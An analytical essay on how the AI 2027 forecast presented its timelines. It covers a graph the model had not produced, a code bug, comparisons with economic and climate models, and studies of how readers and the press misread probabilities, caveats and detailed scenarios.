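AI 2027's own wording allowed readers to think that its dates came from its research. The front page accurately said that trends had "informed" the story, but the preview text that Kokotajlo and colleagues supplied for shared links reads "A research-backed AI scenario forecast." The AI Futures Project stands by its description of the supplements as research supporting the predictions, because the research had helped its members form their own views. But research can support a prediction by producing it or by agreeing with it afterwards,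 and a reader who sees a year in the title and a simulation of arrival dates in the appendix will naturally assume that the research produced the prediction. Astral Codex Ten's launch post included the dates in its short plot summary, with an intelligence explosion in mid-2027 and superintelligence by early 2028.

Lifland told the AXRP podcast that the title *AI 2027* had made people focus on the timeline more than the team expected, and Kokotajlo said much the same. In its formal reply, the AI Futures Project wrote that people familiar with AGI forecasting know that it involves guesswork, and that the project could perhaps have made this clearer to everyone else.

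Lifland was franker in the earlier discussion, where he acknowledged that Alexander and others had sometimes cited the sheer length of the supplementary research as a reason to take the scenario seriously. He also said that earlier forecasts had frustrated him by hiding how much they relied on guessed inputs, and that he might now be doing the same. He had not thought about adding a prominent warning, perhaps because he considered the guesswork obvious. When someone suggested one, he hesitated because outsiders might then dismiss a forecast he thought was informative, but he added that this might be motivated reasoning.

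None of this suggests that the forecaster meant to mislead, but he had been annoyed by the same fault in other people's work and was well placed to foresee it in his own.

### A curve the model had not produced

The clearest case of false rigour in AI 2027 is a graph on its website, in a box explaining why the authors expected a superhuman coder in early 2027. The box first mentioned their timelines forecast, then described METR's trend, then showed a curve of rising time horizons with the words "Such is the capability progression in our scenario". Alexander later shared a version of the curve as "AI 2027's prediction". When new models fell on the curve, Kokotajlo wrote that the data seemed consistent with the scenario's "controversial superexponential prediction", though it was "way too early to call".

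The timelines model had not produced this curve. titotal spent several weeks questioning the team about it. He noticed that the caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. The point for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at 30 minutes when it should have been at 15. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were missing because, the authors explained, their time horizons were too short to mean anything. titotal asked why GPT-3's 2 seconds were meaningless if GPT-3.5's 8 seconds were not, and pointed out that the curve looked worse with the missing points included.

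Lifland confirmed that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. It left out AI-assisted research and crudely compensated by using 15% instead of 10%. He then ran the real simulation, kept only the runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story, and plotted them next to the published curve. The curve lay at the very edge of these runs. He had planned to replace it with a real run before publication but ran out of time.

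The model also had a mistake that nobody found until months later. titotal had observed that the curve took about a year and a half to go from 8 seconds to 16 and only a year to go from 16 to 30, a drop of about a third, not 15%. The AI Futures Project discovered that its code had applied the 15% to doublings of the logarithm of the time horizon. Doubling a number's logarithm squares the number. If the horizon is in seconds, the steps go from 10 to 100 to 10,000, so the curve bends upwards much more sharply than the caption implies.

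The group apologised for the bug and agreed that it should have plotted a real run or labelled the curve clearly. It still thought titotal was making too much of the mistake, because it had not described the curve in the text as the model's output, and most people who saw the curve on social media had never heard of the model. The group also argued that the mistake had weakened its own case. The published curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. Measured against such a run, the new AIs would have been ahead of schedule, which would have been stronger evidence for short timelines.

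The group is probably right about the direction. But titotal's complaint was that people would treat the fit between new data and the curve as a test of the AI 2027 forecast. Because the curve didn't come from the model, that fit is not evidence for or against the model. The AI Futures Project grants that readers who did know about the model could plausibly have assumed that the curve came from it. Readers could make that mistake even if every sentence in the box was true.

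### Chameleons

Paul Pfleiderer, a finance professor at Stanford, described a related problem in *Chameleons* (2014), an essay on the misuse of theoretical models in economics. A skilled theorist can usually find assumptions that lead to a desired conclusion. Pfleiderer considers this harmless as an intellectual exercise, but objects when someone applies the conclusion to the real world without checking whether the assumptions hold there. If a critic attacks the assumptions, the model's defenders answer that it is only a model and that all models simplify, but later they go back to using it as policy advice. Pfleiderer calls a model that shifts between these two roles a chameleon.

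One of his examples is a paper by Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz, which concludes that high leverage (funding a bank mostly with borrowed money) is optimal. The conclusion follows if, as their model assumes, people will pay extra for safe, easily available deposits and banks can manage away the risk in their assets. Real banks can't fully do this, so a regulator who relied on the conclusion would be relying on a false assumption.

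AI 2027 fits the first half of this description better than the second. Its superexponential curve was an assumption with little evidence behind it, and some people applied the result to their own lives. But when challenged, its authors kept recommending the model as an aid to decisions. When Ruthenis suggested a footnote saying the graphs were for illustration only, Lifland rejected the wording as too strong because he thought the model deserved substantial weight.

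The package as a whole is harder to defend. titotal complains that when people criticised the time-horizon version, the authors pointed out that they preferred the other one. When he criticised both, Habryka replied that the scenario mattered and that the model had hardly influenced it. Yet anyone who doubted the scenario could be told about the research behind it. Different people gave these answers, and each may have been sincere. But together they had the effect that Pfleiderer describes, because a critic could refute the model without reducing the credibility it had given the scenario.

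### The same charge in climate economics

Economists had a similar argument about integrated assessment models, which combine a simple model of the climate with a model of the world economy. Governments use them to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary value of the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. In 2010 the US government used three such models to arrive at a central figure of $21 a ton.

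In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), the MIT economist Robert Pindyck called models that estimate the economic cost of climate change "close to useless as tools for policy analysis" and wrote that they create a perception of knowledge and precision that is "illusory and misleading". One of his criticisms concerned the discount rate, which determines how much future damage counts today. Modellers have to choose this rate, and reasonable choices give very different cost estimates.

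Another was the damage function, the equation that turns warming into lost output. In William Nordhaus's model, one of the best known, the loss rises roughly with the square of the temperature increase, so doubling the warming does about four times the damage. If the loss rose with the cube, doubling the warming would do eight times the damage. Pindyck objected that economists could not determine from theory or data which equation was right at high temperatures, where a catastrophe would matter most. titotal objects to the 10% rule for the same reason. In both cases the modellers had to pick a curve for conditions that nobody has observed, and the answer depended heavily on their choice.

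John Weyant, who has spent decades comparing such models at Stanford, replied in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (2017) that many of them do not estimate a social cost of carbon. They describe energy, land use and technology in detail, and people use them to learn how these interact, for example how much more it costs to meet a target if one technology is unavailable. Weyant and others had earlier described this approach as modelling for insights, not numbers.

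Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock gave a more practical answer in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2017). US agencies have to compare the costs and benefits of their rules, so they need an estimate of carbon's cost, and leaving it out would amount to setting it at zero. A federal appeals court had already rejected that in a case about fuel economy standards. Metcalf and Stock wanted the government to keep using the models, through a process that outsiders could inspect and scientists could regularly update.

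Weyant's defence works for someone who wants to understand what drives a result, but it does little to justify using the number itself. Metcalf and Stock's defence covers that use, provided somebody really needs the number. No law required the AI Futures Project to give a date for superhuman coders. It gave one because a month-by-month scenario has to date its events, which is a good reason to choose a date but not evidence that the date is right.

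Pindyck suggested relying more openly on expert opinion. A survey of experts may be no more accurate than a model, but readers will recognise it as opinion.

### What a published model reveals

The best argument for publishing a flawed model is that other people can see where its numbers came from and challenge them. Lifland calls this reasoning transparency, and it worked in this case. *The practical value of flawed models* describes a quick session of opening the simulation's code and setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero, because it looked suspicious. That session missed most of what titotal, a physicist, found over weeks of spare time. But neither check would have been possible if the forecasters had said only that 2027 seemed plausible.

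Publication also lets people check a model before its forecast date. The AI Futures Project lists this among its reasons for publishing, since a model that implies particular time horizons along the way can start to look wrong years before anyone knows when AGI arrives. Readers can only make this check if they are shown the right curve.

A model explains the forecasters' reasons only if it includes them. Kokotajlo's first reasons for 2027 were about training AIs on long tasks and about benchmarks running out. During the discussion, he offered to list the evidence that had shaped his views in early 2024. That list would have been more useful than the simulation to a reader who wanted to know why the story was set in 2027.

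### Three remedies

Habryka's remedy is to leave the model out. Nobody could then have accused the AI Futures Project of using a model to make a guess look rigorous. But the modelling had changed what the forecasters believed, so leaving it out would have hidden part of their reasoning, and nobody would have found the bug. Readers might also have drawn the same conclusion about the date from the detailed research on computing power that would still have accompanied the story.

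Another option is to draw the forecast by hand. In June 2025 the blogger dynomight, in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, asked what the mathematics was contributing. A simulation is valuable when the thing being forecast follows well-understood rules with complicated consequences. Simulating global temperature is useful because physicists understand most of the processes, but no human can work through their interactions unaided. A simulation of how many countries will have nuclear weapons would have to cover nearly all of politics, so a sensible forecaster might instead note that nine countries have acquired them in about 80 years, guess at 18 by 2105, and adjust from there.

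In dynomight's view, the time-horizon model is mostly a forecast of how fast one line will rise, so a simulation adds little. It may even make the forecast look weaker than it is, because critics can find faults in the mathematics without giving any reason to think that AI progress will slow down. dynomight therefore took METR's data, drew 50 curves that seemed plausible, and counted how many had reached each threshold by a given year:

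| Time horizon (80% success) | Curves that get there by 2050 | Median date | Range from 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 94% | 2032.3 | 2028.7 to 2039.3 |
| 1 year | 88% | 2034.8 | 2029.5 to 2041.4 |
| 10 years | 54% | 2037.7 | 2029.2 to 2045.0 |

Readers are unlikely to mistake a hand-drawn curve for a law of nature, and those who disagree with it can draw their own with dynomight's tool. But someone who already thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown gains little by drawing ten slow curves and counting them. People may also spread their curves evenly across the page, because drawing ten on top of one another feels silly even when most of the probability belongs there.

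The table can also mislead, because its decimal points make the scribbles look as rigorous as any other data. Only 54% of the curves reach a ten-year horizon by 2050, so 2045 cannot be the date by which 90% of them have done so. The percentiles only make sense if they leave out the curves that do not reach it by 2050. With all 50 curves included, the median for ten years is between 2045 and 2050, not 2037.7.

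The remaining remedy is to publish the model and say on the front page what it did and did not determine. AI 2027 could have done this in about two sentences, saying that the year 2027 was the lead author's median when the team began writing, and that the simulation came later and changed none of the dates in the story. The main drawback, which worried Lifland, is that readers might stop taking the forecast seriously. Some would, but to the extent that they had trusted it because they thought the simulation had produced the date, they would be right to trust it less. Labels also don't always prevent misattribution. Lifland told AXRP that journalists attributed his numbers for the later model to Kokotajlo, even though the website identified them as Lifland's right beside the graphs. The team responded by displaying Kokotajlo's numbers instead.

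This option takes the least work of the three, and it keeps what the other two give up. The authors have since done part of it. They added a note on mode and median to the foreword and a disclaimer about intuition to the supplement, and they revised the box with the unfaithful curve so that the graph also shows real runs of the model. Lifland and Jurkovic have also marked several dated corrections in the timelines supplement. The authors still have not said in the foreword that the simulation left the story's dates unchanged.

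## How lay readers and the press treat model outputs

Suppose a doctor tells three patients that a treatment has an 80% chance of working. The first might misread this as meaning that the symptoms will ease by 80%. The second might understand the number but never ask whether it comes from a trial of 5,000 people or from the doctor's hunch. The third might tell the family that the treatment works, without mentioning the 20% chance that it won't. Explaining percentages would help only the first patient.

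Readers of forecasts can make the same mistakes. Researchers have studied all of these mistakes, mostly in work on elections, official statistics and medical evidence. None of the experiments described here used AI 2027, so any conclusion about its readers is an inference.

### Win probabilities and vote shares

Election forecasters often combine polls into a probability that a candidate will win. Most people are more familiar with vote shares, and a small lead in vote share can mean a high probability of winning. In *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2020) gives the example of a candidate polling at 52%, with a standard error (the typical size of the error) of 2 points. Journalists used to call such a race a statistical dead heat, because a tie is only one standard error away. But on a bell curve, 84% of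 the probability lies on the winning side of a tie, so a forecaster could use the same polls to report an 84% chance of victory.

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested what people make of the two numbers. They showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race in which candidate A shared most of the reader's views. Some people saw A's expected vote share, some saw the equivalent probability of winning, and some saw both. Everyone then estimated both numbers. These were the average answers when A had the largest lead:

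| What people saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they gave |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

The right answers in both rows were a 55% vote share and an 87% chance of winning. People who saw the probability expected a landslide, while people who saw the vote share thought A's chances were not much better than a coin toss. Some mistook the chance of winning for the vote share. Among those who saw only a probability, 8.6% gave a vote share within one point of it. Only 0.6% of people who had seen no probability gave a vote share that high or low.

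The political analyst Nate Silver objected that the experiment shows that people are underconfident. Gelman found no evidence for this, but the published figures contain some, since people who read 87% answered about 70%. They were underconfident about who would win and overconfident about the margin. Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen found a similar pattern in their own studies, which Gelman also reviewed. People shown the 2016 forecast as a probability expected Hillary Clinton to get 60.5% of the vote, when the forecast was 52.6%. People shown the margin underestimated her chance of winning. Urminsky concluded that publishing only the margin is also a problem if the aim is to give people accurate beliefs.

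It is less clear whether these mistakes change what people do. Westwood and colleagues had 1,171 people play a voting game. Players started with $15, could pay $1 to vote for their team, and gained or lost $2 depending on whether it won. Before deciding, they saw a randomly chosen vote share and probability of winning. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the probability was 20 points away from even, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away. The vote share had no detectable effect. Players who did well on a numeracy test reacted much like everyone else, so a poor grasp of probability doesn't seem to explain the result. Urminsky and Shen, however, found no significant effect on whether people said they would vote in the real election. Gelman considered that result too noisy to settle the question.

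Readers could easily treat the modal year in an AI forecast (the single most likely year) as a deadline or release date, because that is how they most often see years used. They can't confuse vote share with probability, as readers of election forecasts can, because AI forecasts have no vote share.

METR's time horizons are similarly easy to misread. o3's horizon of about 110 minutes means that it has a 50% success rate on tasks that take people about that long. Someone who sees the figure on a graph might suppose that o3 can work alone for 110 minutes, or that it reliably finishes any job of that length, but neither follows. Even titotal and the AI Futures Project, who had studied the measure closely, disagreed about what an infinite horizon would mean.

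### Equations, charts and unearned trust

Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too impressed by mathematics. To test this, Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate two real research abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing among Torres Strait islanders and the other about how a criminal record affects job prospects. He chose one abstract at random and added a sentence that mentioned a mathematical model and gave its equation. The sentence came from a paper on reaction times, and the equation made no sense in either abstract.

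| Field of the reader's degree | Readers | Average effect of the equation on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | 1.3 points lower |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points higher |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 points higher |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points higher |
| All readers | 200 | 4.7 points higher |

The results for the first two groups could easily be due to chance. In the other groups, the equation raised readers' ratings, and people who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as susceptible as those who had read between 10 and 100. But the average gain was small, at 4.7 points out of 100, and Eriksson tested only one equation and two abstracts. His readers also rated the quality of the research, not whether they believed its conclusion.

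The evidence about charts is weaker. In 2014 Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported that people were more likely to believe a new drug worked if its description came with a simple bar chart, even though the chart only repeated numbers from the text. In their first experiment, 28 of the 29 people who saw the chart said the drug worked, compared with 21 of the 31 who didn't see it. Tal and Wansink thought the chart persuaded people because it looked scientific.

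In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen (2017) repeated Tal and Wansink's chart experiments four times, with 623 people in total, and could not reproduce the finding that adding a chart makes text more persuasive. The chart sometimes made it less persuasive, though it may have helped people understand the numbers slightly better. In the first attempt, 87% of people who saw the chart believed that the drug worked, compared with 90% of those who saw only text. Dragicevic and Jansen did not repeat Tal and Wansink's third experiment, which used a chemical formula instead of a chart.

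These experiments give little support to titotal's worry that graphs alone would make casual readers trust the forecast. But readers may assume the evidence is solid anyway.

In *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about how well eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. Some versions labelled the evidence high quality, some labelled it low quality, and one had no label. People who saw the "low" label trusted the information less than people who saw no label, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers varied). They also thought eye protection was less effective. The "high" label made no significant difference, which suggests that people who were told nothing about the quality of the evidence treated it as high.

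If readers of AI 2027 behaved the same way, calling the scenario "research-backed" may have added little to their trust, because they would already have assumed the research was good. Stating that the timelines model rested largely on guesses would have lowered their trust. Lifland's worry about a prominent warning therefore seems justified. Schneider and colleagues see an ethical dilemma here for health officials, who may want people to take a precaution even when the evidence for it is poor. The dilemma is much smaller for forecasters whose stated goal is accuracy.

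People with money at stake may also trust a faulty model. On the night of the 2018 US midterm elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt then rose above 50% and yields on US government bonds rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. They see this as a sign that traders were following the forecast, though some traders may instead have been misreading the same early counts.

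### Caveats that readers notice and caveats they miss

Many scientists and journalists fear that admitting uncertainty will lose them the public's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and another on the BBC News website. In the first, people read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in the UK, 1,484,000. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

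Both caveats made people see the number as less certain, but the sentence had a much stronger effect. It also lowered their average rating of trust in the number from 4.52 to 3.51. The range lowered it only to 4.31, a drop that could have been due to chance. When van der Bles and colleagues combined all four experiments, ranges slightly reduced trust in the number but barely affected trust in the people who produced it. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with COVID-19 statistics in a survey of 10,519 people.

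In one experiment, people who read that unemployment had fallen by "an estimated 116,000" thought the number was just as certain as people who read only "116,000" did. Forecasters who rely on words such as "estimated" or "informed by" may think they have warned readers when most have not noticed the warning.

In the BBC experiment, 1,531 participants read a real news story about unemployment. When the story gave the rate as 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%, readers noticed a little more uncertainty and trusted the number no less. But individual reactions can vary more than these averages suggest. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports earlier studies in which 25% to 49% of people thought a source that gave a range seemed honest and competent, while 8% to 20% thought it seemed dishonest and incompetent.

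Readers also paid little attention to how wide a range was. Van der Bles and colleagues halved the unemployment range for some people and doubled it for others, and this made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. They suggest that people could not tell whether a range was wide without something to compare it with. Lifland's 80% range for a superhuman coder ran from 2026 to after 2050, and readers may have gathered that he was uncertain without realising how uncertain he was.

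A range shows how far the answer might be from the central estimate if the method is sound, but not whether the method is sound. Publishing the timelines model's ranges probably did little to reduce trust in the forecasters, but readers could not tell from the ranges that there were problems with the equations. To learn that, readers needed a statement about the quality of the evidence, like the one Schneider and colleagues tested.

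### When the projection changes

Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, ran five survey experiments on COVID-19 models with more than 6,000 Americans. They found that emphasising a model's uncertainty could reduce trust in some contexts, while playing it down could raise support for science-based policy in the short term. If the projection was later reversed, however, that gain could shrink and trust in science could fall.

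The experiments also tested alarming accounts that dwelt on the worst projections. According to *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), a summary from Cornell University, such accounts increased support for using models to guide policy by 21%, mostly among people who knew less about science. This may be relevant to AI 2027, which also paired a model with a frightening story. But participants were judging whether governments should use models, and their ability to judge whether a particular model was right may not have changed.

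Epidemic modellers had to make reversals of this kind in public, and a model that changes often can get a reputation for being wrong in both directions. In April 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle forecast about 60,000 US deaths in the first wave of COVID-19. The country passed that number before the end of the month and had more than 125,000 confirmed deaths by 1 July, as *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking* recounts. The institute made several major revisions, yet *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* lists its model among those that wildly exaggerated death rates and hospital admissions.

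In Medical News Today's *Difficulties in communicating COVID-19 science made clear in new study*, Sarah Kreps said that politicians and the media can acknowledge the uncertainty in models without undermining confidence in science. In some of her own experiments, though, stating the uncertainty reduced trust. The case for stating it early is that readers who expect a number to change have less reason to feel misled when it does.

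### The newspapers in January 2026

The AI Futures Project went through its own public revision after it released the AI Futures Model at the end of December 2025. Several newspapers and magazines reported that a leading AI expert had delayed the date of humanity's possible destruction. The AI Futures Project published a list of their mistakes:

| Mistake | Outlets |
|---|---|
| Implying that the authors had been confident that a milestone would arrive in 2027 | *Guardian*, *Inc*, *Daily Mirror* |
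| Comparing the old modal year with the new model's output at its median settings | *Guardian*, *Independent*, *Washington Post*, *Daily Mirror* |
| Comparing the old modal year with Kokotajlo's new median | *Washington Post* |
| Presenting the website's default forecast, which used Lifland's settings, as Kokotajlo's | *Guardian*, *Independent*, *Washington Post*, *Daily Mirror* |

The middle two mistakes exaggerate how much Kokotajlo changed his mind. His median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. Measuring from the modal year of 2027 makes the delay seem to be about three and a half years.

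The error grows if a journalist confuses the two forecasters. Lifland's own median for AGI was January 2035 by then, so a journalist who mistook that date for Kokotajlo's and compared it with 2027 would report a delay of more than seven years, although neither forecaster had moved his median by more than about four years since April 2025. The website's default showed the model's output rather than Lifland's final judgement, so this example only roughly indicates the size of the error.

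These comparisons were easy to get wrong. Besides the mode and the median, the website gave a third kind of date, the result of a single run with every input set to its median. The AI Futures Project conceded that it had not displayed its new mode or its old medians prominently, so a careful journalist would have had to search for two numbers of the same kind.

But some of the information was easy to see, in the November note on the scenario's front page and beside the graphs on the new website. The experiments on caveats tested people who had just read the caveat, whereas most people who read about AI 2027 in a newspaper saw only what the journalist had kept.

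The headlines left out even more. *Inc* wrote "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". In the scenario, humanity ends in 2030, and only in one of the two endings. Lifland told AXRP that he put the chance of a misaligned AI (one with goals its makers did not intend) killing all humans below 50%, and that many of the authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the story. The *Daily Mirror* promised to reveal "exactly how long is left", although the forecasters' ranges covered decades.

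Lifland told AXRP that the title had drawn attention to the date, and that some readers fixed on the exact year or were annoyed to discover that it was not the authors' median. He still thought many people had changed their minds in the right direction, because they now took seriously the idea that AGI could come quickly. A reader can get the year wrong and the broader message right, but this defence assumes that the message is right. Someone who doubts the forecast will see the same change of mind as part of the harm.

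### Better formats for a one-off forecast

Many people have seen election polls turn out well or badly, but nobody has seen AGI arrive. Readers therefore have even less to help them judge how far to trust a forecast that gives it a 30% chance by a certain year. That is a reason to expect at least as much misreading as in the election experiments.

The results on ranges may apply less well to forecasts. Van der Bles and colleagues studied facts about the present, such as how many people are unemployed, not predictions. A range of a few tenths of a percentage point can seem like careful measurement, but a range of several decades might seem like an admission that nobody knows, and so could reduce trust more than their results suggest. The COVID-19 experiments are also hard to apply directly, because reactions to the models depended partly on which political party was criticising them. The tendency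 to assume that evidence is good seems to depend less on the subject, although people may be more willing to assume this of a public health graphic than of a story from a small nonprofit.

With those reservations, the experiments suggest that forecasters can reduce confusion by putting the two numbers that people mix up next to each other. When Westwood and colleagues showed people both a vote share and a probability, the proportion who gave the probability as the vote share fell from 8.6% to 2.1%, but these people judged the chance of winning less accurately than those who saw only the probability. For AI 2027, the equivalent would have been to print Kokotajlo's modal year and median together wherever the date appeared, including in the summary that journalists were most likely to copy.

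Forecasters can also give a count instead of a probability. Psychologists have found that people understand "850 out of 1,000" better than "85%" when the event happens only once. A forecaster with a simulation can easily do this, for example by saying that a superhuman coder arrived by the end of 2027 in 30 of every 100 runs. But this wording could make readers trust the forecast too much, because it sounds as though someone had observed 100 futures. Forecasters should therefore explain that each run is one combination of their own guesses.

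A numerical range shows more clearly than vague wording that an estimate might be off. To show that the method itself might be wrong, a plain statement that the evidence is weak works better than a range, so forecasters who want to convey both kinds of doubt need to include a range and a statement. They could write that Kokotajlo's median was 2028, give the earliest and latest plausible dates, and say that this range was very wide and that the estimate relied heavily on judgement that nobody could yet check.

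Forecasters can also test the wording on a few readers before publishing it. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* describes a trial of the instructions for a COVID-19 home test. Among people who should have quarantined, 33% of those who read the officially authorised instructions failed to do so, compared with 14% of those who read a version that researchers had carefully tested beforehand. The AI Futures Project collected comments on its drafts. It could also have shown the front page to twenty strangers for two minutes each and asked them when the authors expected AGI.

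## What a narrative adds to a forecast

A story needs details, and each one makes it less likely that events will follow the story exactly, yet readers tend to feel that details make a story more likely. A reader can picture China stealing the leading AI model in early 2027, just as AIs are about to automate coding, more easily than the bare claim that "China steals an AI model", and the detailed version also supplies a motive. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found AI 2027 very effective as fiction, a thriller that looks like science, as Michael Crichton's do.

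### Ten likely steps

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if all the steps before it have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 80% a step, it is about 11%. A reader can agree that each step is likely without noticing that the whole story will probably not happen.

This calculation gives the chance of the exact story. The ending can be much more likely if events can reach it by other routes. If the exact story has a 35% chance, and a third of the other futures reach the same ending, the chance of that ending is 35% plus a third of 65%, or about 57%.

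Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in AI 2027 gives only the probability of that one path. A critic can also make almost any forecast look absurd by splitting it into enough steps and giving each one slightly too low a probability. For example, a government may be much less willing to pause AI research once a rival country is a few months behind, so a critic who judges that step by today's politics will underestimate the chance that research continues.

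### The invasion of Poland

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) studied people who judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Two events can't be more likely together than either is alone, and the paper named this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The forecasters also answered a question about oil, and 245 students answered one about a flood. These were the average answers (geometric means, which a few very high guesses cannot dominate):

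| Outcome in 1983 | Outcome alone | Added cause | Outcome with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

The superpowers could have broken off relations for many reasons, so a break for any reason had to be at least as likely as a break along with an invasion of Poland. Yet the forecasters who were asked about a break along with an invasion gave an estimate more than three times as high as those who were asked about a break alone.

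Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to ask how likely a break in US-Soviet relations would be if the Soviet Union had already invaded Poland. That probability is high, which raises their estimate that both events will happen. The effect is larger when the cause isn't obvious. Anyone who imagines Americans using 30% less oil will already be thinking about higher prices, so mentioning them adds less.

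The Polish result can be read more charitably. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the longer version may have reminded people of a danger that the others had overlooked. In that case, the forecasters without the story gave too low a number. The experiment shows that the two groups could not both be right, but not which was closer to the truth. Someone who becomes more worried about AI after reading AI 2027 may likewise have noticed a risk they had overlooked or been swayed by a good plot, and they can't tell which from how it feels.

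People also make the mistake when they see both options, so a blind spot cannot explain all the results. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 doctors to rank the symptoms that a patient with a blood clot in the lung might have. The list included both partial paralysis, which is very unusual in such patients, and partial paralysis with shortness of breath. On average, 91% ranked the pair as more likely than partial paralysis alone.

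Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce this mistake. In another experiment, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When students were asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% made the mistake, and only 11% did when they first estimated how many of the men were over 55. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Jason Collins recounts the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that counts can make many such biases disappear. Readers of a scenario can use the same method. Before they start, they can write down in how many of 100 futures the ending happens by any route, which is the most that could follow the story's route.

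### What writers learn from the details

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was feasible and help set limits on its probability. They objected to using scenarios as the main way to judge how likely something is. One problem is that a plan usually succeeds through a series of likely steps, which makes a good story, but can fail in many ways that are each unlikely. A slowdown in AI might come from a chip shortage, a financial crash, a new law or a dozen other causes. None of these makes a convincing plot on its own, even if it is quite likely that at least one of them will happen.

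Even when a forecast's numbers are weak, writing a story forces the writer to fill in what an abstract claim leaves out. To write a scene in which humanity slows down because AI has become dangerous, for instance, they have to decide who finds the evidence, who has the authority to stop the work, how long a pause lasts and what a rival country does in the meantime. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They say that describing the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed how likely they thought something was. One example is the hopeful ending, which they could not make realistic without a rushed solution.

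But a writer who finds a gap in the story can also cover it up with invented detail. Tversky and Kahneman describe a lawyer who guesses at unknown facts, such as a motive, and so makes a case more coherent but less probable. Readers see only the finished scenario, so they can't tell which scenes the writer found hard to believe. They would learn more if forecasters marked the places where they had struggled.

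A concrete story also gives critics something specific to contradict, and several people responded to AI 2027 with stories of their own. Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025) answered its call for alternatives with *A Medium Scenario*, in which AI causes serious dangers without becoming superintelligent. They wanted to illustrate a plausible future and identify threats to prepare for, and they expected to be wrong about the details and probably some larger things too.

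### One story for many futures

Defenders of a scenario can also say that it represents a whole class of similar futures, so it doesn't matter that the exact story is unlikely. The ten-step example shows how strong this defence can be. Suppose each step still has a 90% chance of happening even if an earlier one fails. The story then has a 35% chance of coming true exactly and a 39% chance of being wrong about just one step, so it could be a good guide to 74% of futures.

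The defence is much weaker if the rest of the story depends on the prediction that failed. To use it fairly, forecasters have to say in advance which parts of the story could change without affecting its message. Otherwise they could dismiss any failed prediction as a minor detail, and critics would have nothing to contradict. In AI 2027, the company could have a different name and China could steal the model six months later. But little of the warning would remain if AIs never sped up AI research much, or never developed goals of their own.

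The AI 2027 team was inconsistent about the date. It kept the story set in 2027 after Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved, as if the year were a minor detail, but put the year in the title.

The example also shows why a story that always follows the most likely next step gives an unusual picture of the future. It contains no surprises, although 65% of futures contain at least one. If most of the surprises are delays, events in the story will also happen too early.

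### War games over Taiwan

Kokotajlo and colleagues' comparison with US war games over Taiwan fits the later part of AI 2027. A war game starts by supposing that China has invaded, and the players work out what each side would do next. The story similarly explores what companies and governments would do once AIs could automate AI research. The tabletop exercises behind it were even closer to a war game, because players had to respond to one another's moves.

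The comparison with war games does not help to justify the date in an AI scenario. Officers don't play a war game to find out when an invasion will happen, and they can learn from one without believing that war is likely. Military planners also know far more about their starting conditions than AI forecasters do, such as the width of the Taiwan Strait and the range of a missile. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that superhuman AI would depart even further from past cases than a third world war would.

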